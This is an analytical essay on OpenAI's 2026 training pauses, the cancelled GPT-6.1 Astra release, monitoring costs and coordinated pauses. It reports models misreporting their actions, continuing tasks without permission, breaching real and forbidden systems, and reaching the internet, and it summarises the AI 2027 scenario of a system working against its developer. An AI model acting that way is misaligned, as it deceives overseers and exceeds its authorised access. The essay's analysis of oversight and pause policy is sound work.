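On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models instead.

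GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 sometime in October, so customers waited roughly two to six weeks longer than planned for an improved model, and the one they got was a later version.

| Episode | What stopped | What the stop didn't cover | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training and evaluation | 2 weeks |
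| Hold on the largest run | One planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and evaluation | Until August 28 |
| September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Weaker models, and use without tools | Up to 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Its release | Development of later models | Permanent |

### OpenAI's ranking before and after

Anthropic is the best available comparison because it was OpenAI's closest rival and largely carried on. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down while OpenAI was pausing in August. Anthropic found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations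 and internal use* (October 2026) that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a much narrower measure than OpenAI's because it didn't stop training.

OpenAI trailed Anthropic both before and after the pauses. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the best closed model on a widely used index. On November 17, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of every Google model. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on RSI Bench, Yi and Gosai's test of AI research skills, about five points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about ten weeks earlier. OpenAI's models evidently kept improving through the second pause, though they might have improved faster without it.

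These rankings could easily miss the effect of a short pause. If OpenAI had stopped all its research for the full 25 days, a rival that was level beforehand would have ended up about 13% ahead in research labour, assuming the growth rates of the four-week example. If half the research had continued, the gap would have been about 6%.

The effect would be just as small in index points. Claude Fable 5 led the index in June, nine points ahead of GPT-5.4, which was released about three and a half months earlier. If GPT-5.4 was at the frontier when it came out, the top score was rising by at least 2.6 points a month, and a complete 25-day stop would have set OpenAI back a little over two points. A single new model can raise a company's score by more than that, so its ranking also depends on which company released a model most recently.

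Anthropic differed from OpenAI in other ways too. Its computing power was growing by perhaps 10% relative to OpenAI's every four months. If λ is 1, that alone would have gained Anthropic about six days of progress between July and November. Any gap between the two companies in November reflects the pauses, this difference in growth, and many other differences.

Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. According to Forlini, one such model, which OpenAI has never publicly named, played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. If that model was useful for research, losing it may have set OpenAI's research back more than the two-week pause did, but public rankings would not show this.

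We can therefore learn little from the pauses about what would happen after full automation. If OpenAI's research ran at twice its historical pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, 25 days of research equaled about seven weeks at the old pace. At ten times today's pace, 25 days would equal about eight months at today's pace. The same partial stop would then be much easier to see in the rankings and much harder to recover from.

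### A small cost that never ends

OpenAI's new monitoring may eventually delay its work more than either pause did. Automated systems now check the reasoning and actions of its strongest models during training and evaluation. OpenAI estimates that these checks add about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

If the monitoring overhead applied to all of a developer's research, a ten-week project would take 12 weeks on the same chips. After the first such project, monitoring would have delayed the developer as much as the summer pause did, and the delay would keep growing. In the accelerating version of the four-week example, with a λ of 1, the developer would take 18 months instead of 15 to reach ten times today's pace.

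The real burden is smaller because much of a developer's computing power goes to work that OpenAI's estimate doesn't cover. If monitored models account for a third of research computing, the delay over those 15 months is about one month, which is still twice as long as the summer pause. If rivals adopted similar monitoring, they would face a similar delay, and the order of the developers would not change.

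OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if its monitoring system raises the most serious kind of alert and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A 12-hour overnight pause hardly matters at the current pace of research. If research moved ten times faster, the same pause would lose as much progress as is now made in five days, and frequent false alarms would cause significant delays.

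Reviews before each major training run could add to this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company cancelled GPT-6.1, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would take time to write and check, but some of that work could happen while the developer prepares the run, so only the part that holds up training would lengthen the generation time.

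### Holding back a release

A developer that holds back a release doesn't lose time as it would by pausing research, because it can keep training the next model. OpenAI's staff could have used GPT-6.1 for research even though customers couldn't, if they judged that its dishonesty and tendency to exceed instructions were manageable inside the company.

A delayed release may even leave more chips for research. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that within about a week of GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that isn't yet serving a popular new model can use the chips for experiments instead. But it also earns less, which limits how many chips it can buy later.

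Withholding a model also slows competitors that rely on distillation. A leading company that delays releases but continues its research may therefore extend its lead over them, even as it loses customers to other companies. So a government worried about runaway AI research would achieve little by regulating only public releases. It would also have to regulate internal use, since that is where an automated research system has its effect.

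In the summer delay, OpenAI paused some training, which delayed Astra's development, and then took extra time to test the finished product. Its phrase "a certain number of weeks" covers both, so the delay to Astra's release does not measure how much research time the company lost.

### When everyone stops

OpenAI paused alone, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted other companies to pause too. At a staff meeting in September, he discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui, who noted that agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI has also said it will push for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop.

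Unlike a stop by one company, a shared stop could leave the capability gap unchanged. At one point in the four-week example, the leader has 3.1 times the follower's research labour. If only the leader stops for four weeks then, the follower catches up. If only the follower stops, the leader's lead doubles to eight weeks. If both stop for the same four weeks and neither learns from the other, the gap is still 3.1-fold when they resume, and both reach each subsequent level later than they otherwise would have.

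A shared pause would probably help the follower somewhat. The follower could spend the time studying the leader's published work or released models, unless the agreement also forbade that. A developer outside the agreement would gain on all those that paused. A pause in large training runs would do little to restrain a developer that had just finished one, because it could spend the next few weeks improving the resulting model in other ways.

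### Who has a lead to spend?

A leader's clock lead can absorb a pause, but a developer that is level with its rival has no such margin. OpenAI was behind Anthropic in the public rankings, so it had no obvious lead over that company. But Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months. If OpenAI had a clock lead of that length over its Chinese rivals, a complete 25-day stop would have used up about an eighth of it.

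The delay improved safety somewhat. In simulated tests without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of improper requests in a set of cyber tests, up from 59%. OpenAI can't attribute all of this to the pause, since some of the alignment work had begun long before. The improvement also didn't carry over to every later system. Within weeks, another agent had reached the internet and GPT-6.1 had failed its alignment tests. A leading company may therefore have to pause again for each new generation and lose part of its lead each time.

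*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a leader that uses its lead this way. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds evidence that its most advanced AI system is working against it. The company slows down even though a Chinese rival is only months behind. It shuts the system down, returns to an older one, brings in outside safety researchers and trains new systems whose reasoning people can read. It is then roughly level with its rival for some months, and pulls ahead only once a large increase in its computing power takes effect. The authors chose that outcome, so it is not evidence that a real company could do the same.

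The US government provides the extra computing power by transferring most of the other American developers' chips to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. With a λ of 1, two and a half times as many chips make research two and a half times as fast at any given software level. OpenBrain could then make up for a four-week stop in about 19 days. The transfer also removes OpenBrain's American competitors from the race. In 2026, by contrast, the rival best placed to benefit from OpenAI's pauses was another American company.
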